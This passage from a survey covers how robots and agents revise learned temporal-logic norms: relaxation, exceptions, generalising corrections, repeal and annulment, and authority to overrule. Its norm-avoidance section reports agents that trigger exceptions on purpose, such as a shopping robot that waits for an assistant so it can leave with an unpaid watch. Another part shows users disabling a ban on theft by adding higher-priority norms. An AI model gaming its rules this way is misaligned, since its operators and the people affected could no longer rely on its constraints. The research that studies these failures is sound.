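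A list of temporal-logic norms is permissive by default, because an empty list permits every trace. Withdrawing a prohibition therefore gives the robot more freedom, unless another rule still covers the case. To make the default cautious, a designer would have to write a formula that forbids a whole class of actions and then add each permission as an exception.

SocialBot's perfect score on its 1,536 test dialogues applies only to the cautious default. In each dialogue, one user had two preferences and made two statements about sharing them, and another user then asked what the first one likes. The dialogues covered every combination of conflict, preference, statement and question that the researchers had defined. The paper compares the score with guessing among five possible answers, a low bar for a program built to follow the same rules that the researchers' labels express. The dialogues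 also test only one action, sharing a preference. Olson and colleagues are now collecting conversations with real users, which should be a harder test.

### Relaxing and strengthening a norm

Contractions and exceptions both make a norm less demanding, and it helps to have a measure of this that does not depend on wording. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, compare sets of norms by the traces that violate them. Let Viol(N) be the set of traces, among those that can occur, that break at least one norm in N. A revision N′ is

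- a relaxation if Viol(N′) ⊂ Viol(N), so that more traces are permitted
- a strengthening if Viol(N′) ⊃ Viol(N), so that fewer are
- an alteration in every other case.

Their example is a road 10 km long where cars may not exceed 15 km/h, with a fine of 10,000 euros. The road's owner also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the norm defeat its owner's aim. One can relax the norm in the same three places as the shop norm about free samples:

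- **The condition.** The limit applies only in heavy traffic. Cars in light traffic can then finish in time, but those in heavy traffic still take 40 minutes.
- **The prohibition.** The limit rises to 20 km/h, and the trip takes 30 minutes.
- **The deadline.** The limit ends halfway. The first half takes 20 minutes, and a car that averages 20 km/h over the second half finishes in 35.

All three are relaxations, but the first does not achieve the aim when the road is busy. The paper is a preliminary analysis without experiments, and it assumes that the system can observe speed and traffic perfectly.

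Dell'Anna and colleagues also consider cutting the fine to 5 euros. More drivers would then speed, but the same traces would still count as violations. Lowering a norm's weight has a similar effect on an agent that minimises violation cost. The robot breaks the norm more often, but each breach is still a violation, and the robot will say so when asked. A user who thinks the robot did something excusable needs a lower weight, while one who thinks it did nothing wrong needs a relaxation.

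The distinction also determines which checks the robot needs. After a pure relaxation, any plan that obeyed the old rules also obeys the new ones, so if the robot could follow the old set, it can follow the new one. Strengthening a rule doesn't guarantee this. Even a relaxation can let the robot enter a dead end that the old rule kept it out of, so the search for situational conflicts is still worth running. If a correction relaxes one norm and strengthens another, for example by letting customers pay monthly but requiring them to sign at the till, only comparing the complete old and new sets of norms shows what has changed.

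### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

When a norm has an exception, an agent that benefits from the forbidden act has a reason to make the exception apply. Benoît Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, and mentions people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside. In an artificial example, a "vegan" version of Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except in self-defence, when it may eat an orange one next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent does best by seeking out orange ghosts.

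The shopping robot could do the same without any learning. Suppose its user has accepted an exception to rule 1 that applies whenever an assistant is present. The robot has money for one item, and before the exception its best trip left one item behind, for a violation cost of 1 under rule 2. Now it can buy the glasses, wait until an assistant walks past and leave with the unpaid watch as well, which brings the violation cost of both rules to zero. The planner would choose this trip because it minimises violation cost, and waiting for the exception to apply adds none.

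Alcaraz distinguishes breaking a norm that is in force (a violation) from doing what it forbids while an exception applies (non-compliance). Non-compliance is acceptable in two cases. In the first, something other than the agent triggered the exception, and no compliant route leads to the goal. In the second, the agent triggered the exception while following a compliant route to another legitimate goal, and had no compliant route that would not have triggered it. The printed definition classes non-compliance as avoidance, the unacceptable kind, if either case fails to apply. That would condemn nearly all non-compliance, but his examples show that either case alone is enough to excuse the agent.

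To detect its own part in an exception, the agent learns a value Q_D(s, a, n) for each action a in state s and each norm n. It is 0 if the norm should stay in force after that action and −1 if an exception should defeat it. The agent is responsible for the defeat if

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n) for some other available action x,

that is, if it could have done something less likely to defeat the norm. The remedy is to rank what the agent cares about in strict order, with reward last. Alcaraz compared three versions with an agent that only maximises reward, on six small hand-built cases.

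| Agent | What it cares about, most important first | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Violations; non-compliance with norms it defeated itself; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but with goals reached and then all other non-compliance before reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but excusing a defeat on a compliant route to another goal | 6 of 6 |

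In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The reward-only agent waits at the stop to collect more passengers and then speeds, while all three versions leave on time. The versions differ when an obstacle blocks a car's road. The car may then drive on the pavement, but it could also take a longer route. Lex ignores the longer route, while the other two versions take it.

Only Lex-O passes the remaining case, in which an agent shares energy with its neighbours and so falls below the level at which it may buy more from the national grid. Under Lex-O the agent shares and then buys, while under the other methods it shares but doesn't buy. Alcaraz thinks buying is right, but accepts that others may disagree and prefer Lex-C. Lex-O's perfect score therefore partly reflects his own view of what the norm is for. The cases are also tiny, and every action in them has a deterministic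 outcome. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label which states count as goals.

A simpler way to protect a disputed norm is to word the exception so that the agent cannot trigger it. "If an assistant has offered it" is harder to arrange than "if an assistant is present", though a robot that can talk could still ask for an offer. Alcaraz's test would detect the robot that waits for the assistant, because that robot could have left at once with only the glasses. The test would not detect two robots that help each other, a problem he leaves open. With an exception for presents, one robot could hand the watch to another, which would carry it out of the shop as a gift.

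## How far one correction should apply

When a user reweighs, repairs or withdraws a rule, she usually has one case in mind. The robot has to decide whether the change also applies to later situations, other people, other agents, and decisions it has already made. The evidence on this comes from robots that infer where objects belong, language-model agents in simulated communities, and logical models of legislation. Almost none of it comes from learned temporal-logic norms.

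### Other situations

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that brings someone a glass of water and sets it beside a laptop, near the edge of the table. The person says, "Not there." She may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge, and her objection fits both rules. On the next delivery, the laptop is in the middle of the table, so the original spot is fine under the laptop rule but still wrong under the edge rule.

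The robot predicts her verdict on each possible spot in three ways:

- Memory finds the three most similar scenes in which she judged the same action, and lets them vote.
- A hand-written grammar generates about 1,800 possible rules for each site, and each rule has a weight that reflects how well it fits her verdicts.
- An open learner fits a simple statistical model to the facts the camera reports, such as which objects are present and where. It can pick up requirements that none of the listed rules expresses.

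After each verdict, the program multiplies each rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it did not, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are only three rules, and the glass can go only in the original spot or in the middle of the table.

| Rule | Weight at the start | After "Not there" | After she judges both spots with the laptop in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
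| Keep drinks away from the laptop | 40% | 49% | 99.6% |
| Keep drinks away from the edge | 40% | 49% | 0.3% |
| Any spot will do | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

Her objection nearly eliminates the third rule and leaves the other two with equal weight. When the laptop moves, each spot has about a 51 percent chance of being acceptable. The program asks a question when its best option falls between 25 and 75 percent and it has a question left. Her answer covers every available spot. Here she allows the original spot and rejects the middle, which resolves the uncertainty. The real program also moves every weight slightly back towards its starting value before each delivery, so old verdicts count for less over time.

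To combine the three predictions, the program gives the rules a weight of 0.6 and the other two methods 0.2 each. For each verdict she gives, it then multiplies each method's weight by the probability that method had assigned to the verdict beforehand. If memory had given a verdict 80 percent and the rules had given it 40 percent, memory's weight would double relative to that of the rules. But when the scene is almost identical to one in which she has already judged that action, the program uses only memory's prediction.

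Zhang and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated sites with 36 scored decisions each. An acceptable action earned 1 point, an unacceptable one lost 1 point, a question lost half a point, and holding off earned nothing.

| Method | Points per decision, all situations new | Points per decision, about 62% repeats | Questions per site, new / repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 | None allowed |
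| Combined method | 0.564 | 0.650 | None allowed |
| Memory alone, may ask | 0.532 | 0.651 | 2.79 / 2.15 |
| Combined method, may ask | 0.583 | 0.681 | 1.65 / 1.31 |
| A robot told the true rule | 0.864 | 0.853 | None needed |

Without questions, the gain in new situations is nearly three points per site. The combined method still scores far below a robot that knows the rule, partly because the camera misreads some facts and partly because the researchers removed the true rule's whole family from the robot's grammar. Giving memory priority also helps. In a separate comparison with many repeats, the combination scored 0.699 with that priority and 0.656 without it, about the same as memory alone (0.653).

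In two simulated trials, a robot pushed objects to places that a hidden rule allowed, and in half of the runs the rule changed without warning. Two language-model agents did better in some respects. One was built on GPT-6.1 Sol and could edit its own notes. The other adapted CarryOn, a system that keeps revisable memories of users and scenes.

| Trial | Method | Accepted, of 120 | Wrong actions attempted | Optional questions | Accepted after a rule change, of 30 |
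|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CRAFT | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| 1 | GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| 2 | CRAFT | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| 2 | CarryOn adaptation | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

The language-model agents also timed out on seven and nine decisions respectively under a 60-second limit, so their totals might have been higher with more time. Each trial had only six pairs of runs, too few to establish which method is better overall. But CRAFT accepted fewer correct placements after a rule change in both trials, and in the larger study it did slightly worse than plain memory when the rule changed and situations repeated. An approval can stay in memory after the rule behind it has changed. Deleting old approvals that a new rejection contradicts closed only about 5 percent of the gap to a robot that had the new rule.

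A dispute should be easier in this respect, because the user announces the change. If the robot had recorded which rule each old verdict was about, it could set aside the affected verdicts as soon as she spoke. Other parts would be harder than in the tests, where the feedback came from a program and was always correct, while real people make mistakes and change their minds. CRAFT also compares scenes by how they look, and a robot carrying a watch out of a shop looks the same whether or not it has paid. For a norm about payment, "almost identical" would have to mean that the relevant propositions have the same values.

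A temporal-logic norm specifies when it applies. G applies the rule at every step of every trip, and an exception for presents covers every present from then on. After one objection, the robot could keep several weighted versions of the formula instead of committing to one. This would also protect it from mistaken objections. Roy and Huang's program permanently drops a formula after one contrary label. In the table above, a mistaken rejection of a spot near the edge would lower the laptop rule's weight only from 99.6 to about 95 percent.

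### Corrections that name their context

The person could also have said, "Keep drinks away from the laptop." *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) compares corrections that state when they apply with corrections that do not. Its simulated learner must act on a coloured shape at the right speed and with the right force. If the teacher says "when you see red squares do it gently", the learner accepts the rule for red squares at once. If the teacher says only "no, do it quickly", the rule could be about red things, squares or red squares, so the learner counts the correction as one piece of evidence for each.

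Later approvals separate the three rules. Suppose the learner starts each rule with one count for it and one against. The correction raises all three to two counts in favor out of three. If the teacher then approves a slow action on a red circle, the rule that red things need speed falls to two out of four, and the other two rules stay at two out of three.

The researchers counted how often the teacher had to correct the learner over 100 situations.

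| Learner | Teacher always names the context | Teacher names it for half the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Learns from the whole correction | 5 | 11 |

The problems in the second set were harder, since the random learner made about twice as many mistakes on them, so the difference between 5 and 11 doesn't by itself show the value of naming the context. In both sets, the full learner made about a third as many mistakes as the random one. It is better to compare learners within each column, where the one that learned from the content of a correction made five fewer mistakes than the one that learned from "yes" and "no".

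The learner can also pick up vocabulary when a correction names its context. If the teacher says "red squares" about the shape in front of the learner, the learner can infer that the shape is red and start to work out what "red" covers. It gets no such help from "do it quickly" alone. The researchers made sure that the teacher named every relevant colour at least once. The teacher was a program that always told the truth. A real user who says "red squares" may only be describing what she sees, even though her rule covers everything red. The robot would then be fully confident while applying her correction too narrowly.

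### Other people and other places

The robot can store a correction for the person who made it, for the place, or for everyone. Suppose the shopping robot also runs errands for a neighbour. Its user explains that she has an account at this shop and pays at the end of the month. The neighbour has no account there, and the user has none anywhere else.

| How the robot stores the correction | What goes wrong |
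|---|---|
| For her, in every shop | It carries unpaid goods out of shops where she has no account |
| For this shop, whoever sends it | It takes unpaid goods for the neighbour |
| For everyone, everywhere | It leaves every shop without paying |
| For her, in this shop only | Every other account holder has to explain the same thing again |

The last choice is the safest here, but the correction should apply to anyone with an account at the shop in question. To express that, the formula needs a condition that links a person to a shop, such as account(u, s), which the Tufts parser can't handle.

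Storing a norm for a single speaker works well when the norm concerns only her. SocialBot does this with norms about what it may tell others about a user, so a mistake affects nobody else's information. This approach works badly when the norm affects other people. If a library visitor tells a robot that it may talk loudly to her, the other readers will hear it too.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, stored norms by kind of place. They drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, through ten rooms on a university campus (bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens). In each room, the robot either named a kind of room it had already learned or said that the kind was new, and a person confirmed or corrected it. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as walk, watch or talk loudly. It learned that it was allowed to talk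 loudly only in kitchens.

The robot recorded each permission as a range between 0 and 1, starting at [0, 0] for a "no" or [1, 1] for a "yes" and adjusting it after later answers. For talking quietly in a library, the range was [0, 0.5], which suggests that the answers did not all agree. The robot did not record who gave each answer, so if two librarians disagreed, it would treat the norm as uncertain even if each librarian was sure. It could also put a room in the wrong category. Five of the ten rooms were of a kind it had not seen before, and it mistook one of them for a kind it knew. Without a person to correct it, it would have followed the wrong norms there.

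In law, derogation is when a national norm gives way to a different one in a single region. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, describe it as adding an exception to the national norm. A robot could likewise treat a correction as a local exception until people in other places confirm it. This limits the damage from a mistaken or malicious user, but people have to repeat the same correction in each place. A rule for everyone avoids that repetition but needs someone with the authority to set it.

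### Other agents

If a user corrects one robot, a second robot could learn from the correction by watching or by receiving the rule. *NormGym* gives evidence about learning by watching. In it, a newcomer has to infer a community's hidden norm during 200 steps among six to ten agents in a small grid world, such as a café or a post office. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone marks it for one step. After the 200 steps, the newcomer has to finish tasks without breaking the norm and can no longer revise its belief about what the norm is.

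Claude Opus 5, the best of seven language models tested, succeeded in 55.3 percent of episodes, and in 51.3 percent when the layout was new. The norms it had learned therefore mostly carried over to new layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 percent of episodes, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing it.

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after others behaved acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty and kept this belief. It revised the belief only when its own move was penalized.

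Part of this may come from the set-up, which gave each model a lasting record of violations but showed it other behaviour only for the last ten steps. That does not explain the episode with 173 moves, though, because about 30 of them would have been in view at any time. Another language model judged whether the stated beliefs were correct, and human raters mostly agreed with it. Training a small model on some of the norms raised its success on others from zero to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching.

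A robot that only sees another robot reprimanded may therefore need to be reprimanded itself before it changes. Because the norms are explicit, it can instead be sent the corrected formula, which should work much better. Both robots would need to interpret each proposition the same way. If one counts a signed note as "bought" and the other does not, the same formula will make them behave differently. Copying also spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections, so each copy should carry a record of its source, and withdrawing the original should withdraw the copies.

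### Decisions already made

A correction can also apply retroactively. Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two ways for a legal system to remove a norm. Repeal, which they call abrogation, usually applies only from the time of repeal and leaves earlier effects in place. Annulment cancels all the norm's effects from the start.

They give an example with two norms from 2006. One classes as needy anyone who earns less than 5,000 euros a year, and the other gives needy people a free council house. In 2007, legislators lower the limit to 3,000 euros and grant needy people medical aid. A man earns 4,000 euros and already has a house. If the court annuls the 5,000-euro norm, he was never needy and loses his right to the house. If it repeals the norm, jurists may argue that he keeps the house, but that his old status does not carry over into 2007 and entitle him to medical aid. So some repeals block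 some of a norm's past effects, though never all of them.

In the second part of the work, Governatori and Rotolo turn this into a logic with two timelines. One records the successive versions of the legal system, and the other runs inside each version. An annulment does not rewrite the old version. It creates a new one, in which the norm has no force even for earlier dates. Their worked example uses letters, but it translates easily to a hospital robot that controls visitors' access:

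1. If a visitor comes after eight, record a breach.
2. If she has a breach and the ward is restricted, suspend her pass.
3. If her pass is suspended, she needs an escort.
4. If she has no identity card, she needs an escort.

A woman without an identity card comes to a restricted ward at nine. All four rules apply. Her family then disputes rule 1, and the hospital agrees that the rule was wrong.

| Conclusion about her visit | After repeal of rule 1 | After annulment of rule 1 |
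|---|---|---|
| She committed a breach | Stands | Cancelled |
| Her pass is suspended | Stands | Cancelled |
| She needs an escort | Stands | Stands, because of rule 4 |

Repealing rule 1 reopens none of these decisions, while annulling it reopens everything that rested on it, directly or through other rules, except what has independent support. The program follows the chain of conclusions from the annulled rule and checks whether another rule supports each one.

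Contraction cannot easily do this. In the first part of their work, Governatori and Rotolo defined a contraction for such rules that satisfied all the AGM conditions. Applied here, it would remove the breach but leave the suspension in place. When they made it remove everything that follows from the breach, it also removed conclusions that had other support, such as the need for an escort. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, Rotolo (2010) later found that a related method, which revises the rules themselves, can capture significant aspects of annulment and repeal under some restrictions.

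A learned norm may need to be repealed or annulled. If the shop began monthly billing last week, the robot was right to leave the watch behind before then, and the norm should be repealed. If the shop has always billed monthly and the robot misread what it saw, the norm should be annulled, and any complaint the robot made about customers who left without paying should be withdrawn. The user therefore has to say whether the rule has changed or was never right.

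The Tufts robot cannot make this distinction, because it judges its old trips by its current rules. To offer both options, it would have to keep dated versions of its rules and record which version it used for each decision. It could then say, "I broke no rule I had at the time, but the same trip would break one now."

Annulment should also extend to what the robot has learned. If it fitted the weights of its other norms on the assumption that rule 1 was valid, those weights may be wrong too, and it should fit them again without that rule. Some consequences can't be undone, such as the visit the woman missed, even if the hospital restores her pass.

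### When behaviour changes

An agent that plans from its formulas can act on a correction the next time it plans. CRAFT also applies a verdict at the next decision, because it changes only its estimate of what is acceptable, not the robot's physical skills.

Agents that learn by trial and error respond more slowly to a correction if their rules have been turned into rewards. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes specifications in temporal logic on finite traces and attaches a reward to each. The agent learns to pursue its own goals while collecting those rewards. Once it is trained, its behaviour reflects the rewards, and editing a specification does not by itself change that behaviour.

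A later version, the normative restraining bolt, penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance. As Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains, "if pedestrians are present, stop" is also true when there are no pedestrians. An agent rewarded for satisfying this norm could prolong its run on an empty road to collect more reward. Penalties avoid this, but the agent still needs retraining whenever a norm changes.

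In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, removed part of this delay. Their agent learns a separate set of values for each norm, estimating how many violations each action will lead to. It adds these to the value of its ordinary goal, using a weight for each norm:

choose the action a that maximises Q_goal(s, a) + w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_nQ_n(s, a),

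where s is the current state and each Q₁ … Q_n is minus the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted. For example, suppose crossing a wet floor is worth 10 to a delivery robot and waiting is worth 4. Crossing breaks one norm once, and that norm has weight 8. Crossing then scores 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot waits. If someone withdraws the norm, the robot sets its weight to zero and crosses, without any retraining. Restoring the weight brings the norm back.

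The method works only for norms that the agent has already learned separately, so the kind of correction determines the delay.

| Correction | Agent that plans from formulas | Earlier normative restraining bolt | The 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a norm | Next plan | After retraining | Next action, with the weight at zero |
| Change its weight | Next plan | After retraining | Next action, if the stored values still hold |
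| Add an exception or a new norm | Next plan | After retraining | After learning values for the new formula |

The stored values may become inaccurate because the agent learned them while all its norms were in force. If it no longer avoids wet floors, it will visit parts of the building where its estimates for other norms are poor. Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, where an agent gathers resources and takes them to market. In one scenario, a deadline outranked a ban on dangerous areas. The agent crossed a dangerous area once, because it could not otherwise reach the market in time, and then avoided a second one, although crossing it would have earned more.

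The approach has not carried over to larger problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) found that the 2025 procedure for computing weights cannot be used with the neural networks an agent needs in a complex world such as Pac-Man. Instead, they try out many penalties to find suitable ones. They also keep a single combined objective, with no separate values to switch off, so changing a norm would probably require another search and more training.

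The agent keeps following its old rules during training, even if the user has corrected them. If she has lifted a prohibition, the agent is merely too cautious for a while, but if she has added one, it will keep doing what she has forbidden, and somebody has to take it off the task until the training ends.

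## Who may overrule a learned norm

Before a robot accepts a correction to a norm, it has to consider who is making it. Knowing what a norm is and having the authority to change it are easy to confuse. In a shop, an assistant who handles returns every day may know the returns policy better than anyone but be unable to change it, while the owner can change it even if she has forgotten what it is. The robot should believe the assistant about what the policy is now and follow the owner if she changes it.

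Suppose a hospital robot has learned, by watching hundreds of staff, never to discuss a patient's records with visitors. A patient then tells it that it may talk to her sister about her operation. Her statement is hardly any evidence that the staff's norm is wrong. But the records are about her, so her permission is enough to allow this exception, although it doesn't apply to other patients' records.

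### How much one objection counts as evidence

*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (Olson and Forbus, 2024) gives a method for combining what different people say about a norm. An action can be obligatory, optional or impermissible. A statement such as "you don't have to" supports "optional or impermissible" without choosing between them. The listener estimates the probability that the speaker is sincere. If it is 0.9, the statement gets a weight of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 counts as no information rather than as evidence for the opposite.

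In their example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether people there have to wear shoes in public. His friend Mary tells him in private that they don't, and her statement has a reliability of 0.9. A barista whose boss has just scolded him shouts at a customer to put on her shoes, and his order has a reliability of 0.3. The method multiplies the weights.

| | Mary: not required (0.9) | Mary: no information (0.1) |
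|---|---|---|
| Barista: required (0.3) | Contradiction, 0.27 | Required, 0.03 |
| Barista: no information (0.7) | Not required, 0.63 | No information, 0.07 |

It then discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.73, which leaves 0.86 for "not required", 0.04 for "required" and 0.10 for "no information". The listener accepts a conclusion if the average of its support and the total that does not contradict it is at least 0.9. For "not required", the support is 0.86 and the total that does not contradict it is 0.96 (0.86 plus 0.10). The average is 0.91, so he concludes that the islanders do not require shoes.

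By the same arithmetic, one objector has little effect on a norm that many people have stated. If ten people, each with a reliability of 0.5, tell the shopping robot that it must pay before leaving, the support for that rule is 99.9 percent. One person with a reliability of 0.9 who denies it lowers the support to 99.0 percent. But if she repeats her denial three more times and the robot counts each as new evidence, she outvotes the other ten, and the support for "not required" reaches 91 percent. Olson and Forbus plan to prevent this by counting only each speaker's latest statement.

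An objection weighs more against a norm that the robot has learned only from behaviour. Seeing people pay shows that paying is allowed, so it supports "obligatory or optional". If the user says that nobody has to pay first, she supports "optional or impermissible". Only "optional" fits both. With weights of 0.99 for the behaviour and 0.9 for her statement, "optional" has 89 percent support and no evidence against it, so the robot would accept it. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe the same difficulty in a child who sees someone throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor while nobody objects, and can't tell whether this is required or merely allowed. Their program therefore stores how common a behaviour is separately from how people judge it.

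The method has two limits that matter in disputes. A listener estimates a speaker's reliability from how often the listener would be honest in the speaker's situation, but a robot has no such experience to draw on. Olson and Forbus call this a "cold start problem" and leave it open. More importantly, the result describes only what a group believes, and Olson and Forbus warn against using it to guide an AI system's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

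Authority also cannot be represented as very high reliability. If the hospital robot treated the patient's permission as certain evidence about the norm, it would conclude that it may discuss anyone's records. It is better to write her authority into the norm:

For every record r and visitor v: G (tell(r, v) → agreed(r, v))

Here agreed(r, v) means that the patient whose record is r has agreed to let visitor v hear about it. When she gives permission, agreed(r, v) becomes true and the norm stays the same. Many people who seem to be overruling a norm are only giving permission in this way, and the robot then needs to know only whose agreement counts.

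### Five candidates for the last word

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a case that shows why it is difficult to decide who may overrule a learned norm. A smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

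The parents, as the users, have a strong claim to overrule a learned norm. They live with the system's decisions, and a household device that ignored them would be of little use. Users are also usually the first to notice a mistake. But using a machine does not give a person authority over everyone else it affects, so the shopping robot's user cannot waive the shop's right to be paid.

The right to overrule the norm belongs to the shop, which illustrates the case for letting the owner or the person affected decide. If someone gives up a protection that exists only for her benefit, others have little reason to object. But few decisions affect only one person. In the smart home, the teenager has the most to lose, but he is a minor and his parents are responsible for him. The system may also have trouble telling who owns what.

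For customs, the best authority may be the community whose behaviour the agent learned from. How loudly people may talk in a library depends on what its readers expect of one another, so an outsider can't settle it for them. But no single reader speaks for the rest, and communities can share unjust norms. If the agent decided disputes by counting opinions, a member of a mistreated minority would lose any dispute with the majority.

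The designer or operator sees complaints from many users, can check a change against the rest of the rules and may be liable for any damage. It also has its own interests, such as protecting its image and avoiding liability. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system governed by any one stakeholder will favour that stakeholder and neglect the others.

Public law binds people who never bought the robot or agreed to its terms, and courts and legislatures can correct it. But it doesn't cover most everyday manners, and people rarely enforce all of it. Liao and colleagues ask who would buy a device that reported every offence its owner committed. Laws can also be wrong, and a household may sincerely believe that the law on marijuana is.

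Each candidate has a stronger claim to overrule some norms than others, so it makes sense to assign authority norm by norm. For the shopping robot, a sensible division might look like this.

| Request | Who may decide |
|---|---|
| Choose the watch over the glasses | The user |
| Tell a neighbour what the user bought | The user |
| Take the watch now and pay at the end of the month | The shop |
| Accept a signed note as payment | The shop |
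| Stop treating theft as wrong | Nobody |

### Combining several people's norms

Sometimes several people have a legitimate say and want different things. Liao and colleagues handle this with formal argumentation, in which a program builds arguments from each party's norms, records which arguments attack which, and looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. The norms are hand-written and not in temporal logic.

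In the smart home, the law supplies an argument for calling the police. The parents argue that the home only needs to tell them, and the manufacturer argues that it should not report its customers unless the law requires it. The teenager argues that medical use is not illegal, but the sensors indicate that he is smoking for pleasure, which defeats his argument. Two sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

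The program chooses between them by the values they promote. In the example, legality ranks first and responsibility second. Under one of the two comparison methods in the 2018 paper, the house calls the police, and under the other, the two sides tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would not call the police under the first method. So whoever ranks the values decides the outcome, and the paper takes the ranking as given.

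The teenager in the example has no authority to change the law, but he may have information that the house lacks. If the sensors had shown that he was smoking for a medical purpose, his argument would have defeated the argument for calling the police, and the ranking would not have mattered.

The 2023 version avoids a fixed ranking for as long as it can. It tries four steps in order and stops as soon as no conflicting duties remain:

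1. Work out what each party's norms require on their own.
2. Pool everyone's arguments and see which survive.
3. Pool the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several parties.
4. Apply a further set of norms that decide which party is most competent in this situation.

The third step can resolve a dispute by combining what different parties know, but it can also add to the conflict. In the paper's main example, a smart speaker picks up information about a serious danger to the public. After the second step, it has to choose between two incompatible sets of duties. One is to collect data without permission and report the danger, and the other is to protect its users' privacy. The manufacturer states that a company registered in Norway does business there, and a legal norm requires such businesses to obey data protection law. The third step combines the two, which creates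 a new duty and leaves the speaker with three incompatible sets to choose from.

The fourth step has to settle who has authority, and Liao and colleagues again assume that its norms are given. Their method can therefore show whether the parties really disagree and why each losing party lost, but someone else still has to decide who prevails. In a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, they add that the parties can change during an agent's lifetime, and that keeping their norms separate makes it possible to add or remove a party and to trace who supported each decision.

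### Checking the speaker's role

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a simple authority check into the robot software at Tufts. Before accepting an instruction, the robot considers five questions: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would violate a norm. For the last two, it uses the rule

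obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ),

which means that robot α adopts goal φ if it is obliged to and has no permission to refuse. The obligation depends on who is asking. A supervisor can give ordinary instructions, while certain goals are reserved for an administrator. The robot has permission to refuse anything that might harm someone, including itself.

This check could protect norms if the robot treated "delete rule 1" as an instruction reserved for an administrator. But the two roles describe a person's relationship to the robot, and authority in a norm dispute often has another source. The shop's owner may have no role with the robot and still be the only person who can waive payment. The robot would need roles tied to objects and places, such as "owner of this watch".

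In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface and refused to walk forward because there was no support ahead. It walked when the operator said "I will catch you". Briggs and Scheutz allow exceptions to the safety rule but describe no check on whether the person would catch the robot. In a separate video, they showed a robot refusing because the person lacked authority, and they left systematic tests to future work. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the wording of a refusal also matters. In a dispute, it would help if the robot named the person who could authorise the change.

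Kasenberg and colleagues suggest two protections for their dialogue system but did not build either. Only trusted users could remove norms, and some moral norms might be irremovable. Irremovability alone would be easy to get around, because new norms outrank old ones in this system. A user could leave the ban on theft in place and add "You must leave the store while holding the watch". If the robot then didn't have enough money for the watch, it would steal it, even though the ban would still be among its rules. To protect a norm, the system must therefore also protect its priority and the propositions it uses. Otherwise, someone could disable the ban without editing it by persuading the robot that a smile counts as payment.

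### Claims of ownership

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learns who owns which objects and what it may do with them as a result. The robot's norms are in predicate logic and have no temporal operators, so they can't express borrowing, for example. When the robot tried to throw away a red object, its user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot took this as a claim of ownership, a ban on throwing away that object and a general norm. It then left her other red objects alone because it guessed from their appearance and position that they were hers too.

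Later, a second user told the robot to throw away an object it believed belonged to the first. It refused and apologised. When he claimed that the object was his alone and repeated the request, the robot threw it away. The robot had correctly learned that an owner's wishes outrank other people's, but it accepted his word that he was the owner. If two people both claim an object, the program normally records them as joint owners, which avoids choosing between them but doesn't settle what happens when they want different things. Before doing something so final, the robot could have asked the first user.

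The robot's inferences from objections have the same weakness. Suppose it knows only one person, gives a 20 percent chance that she owns a mug, and has a single rule, which forbids throwing away owned objects. Someone then tells it not to throw away the mug. By Bayes' rule,

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden) = 1 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

One objection has made the robot certain that the mug is hers, and the formula does not depend on who objected. The rule may instead be incomplete, and the mug protected for some other reason. The program considers new rules only when more than 10 percent of the permissions and bans people have given it conflict with its existing rules. Otherwise, it assumes that it was wrong about the owner.

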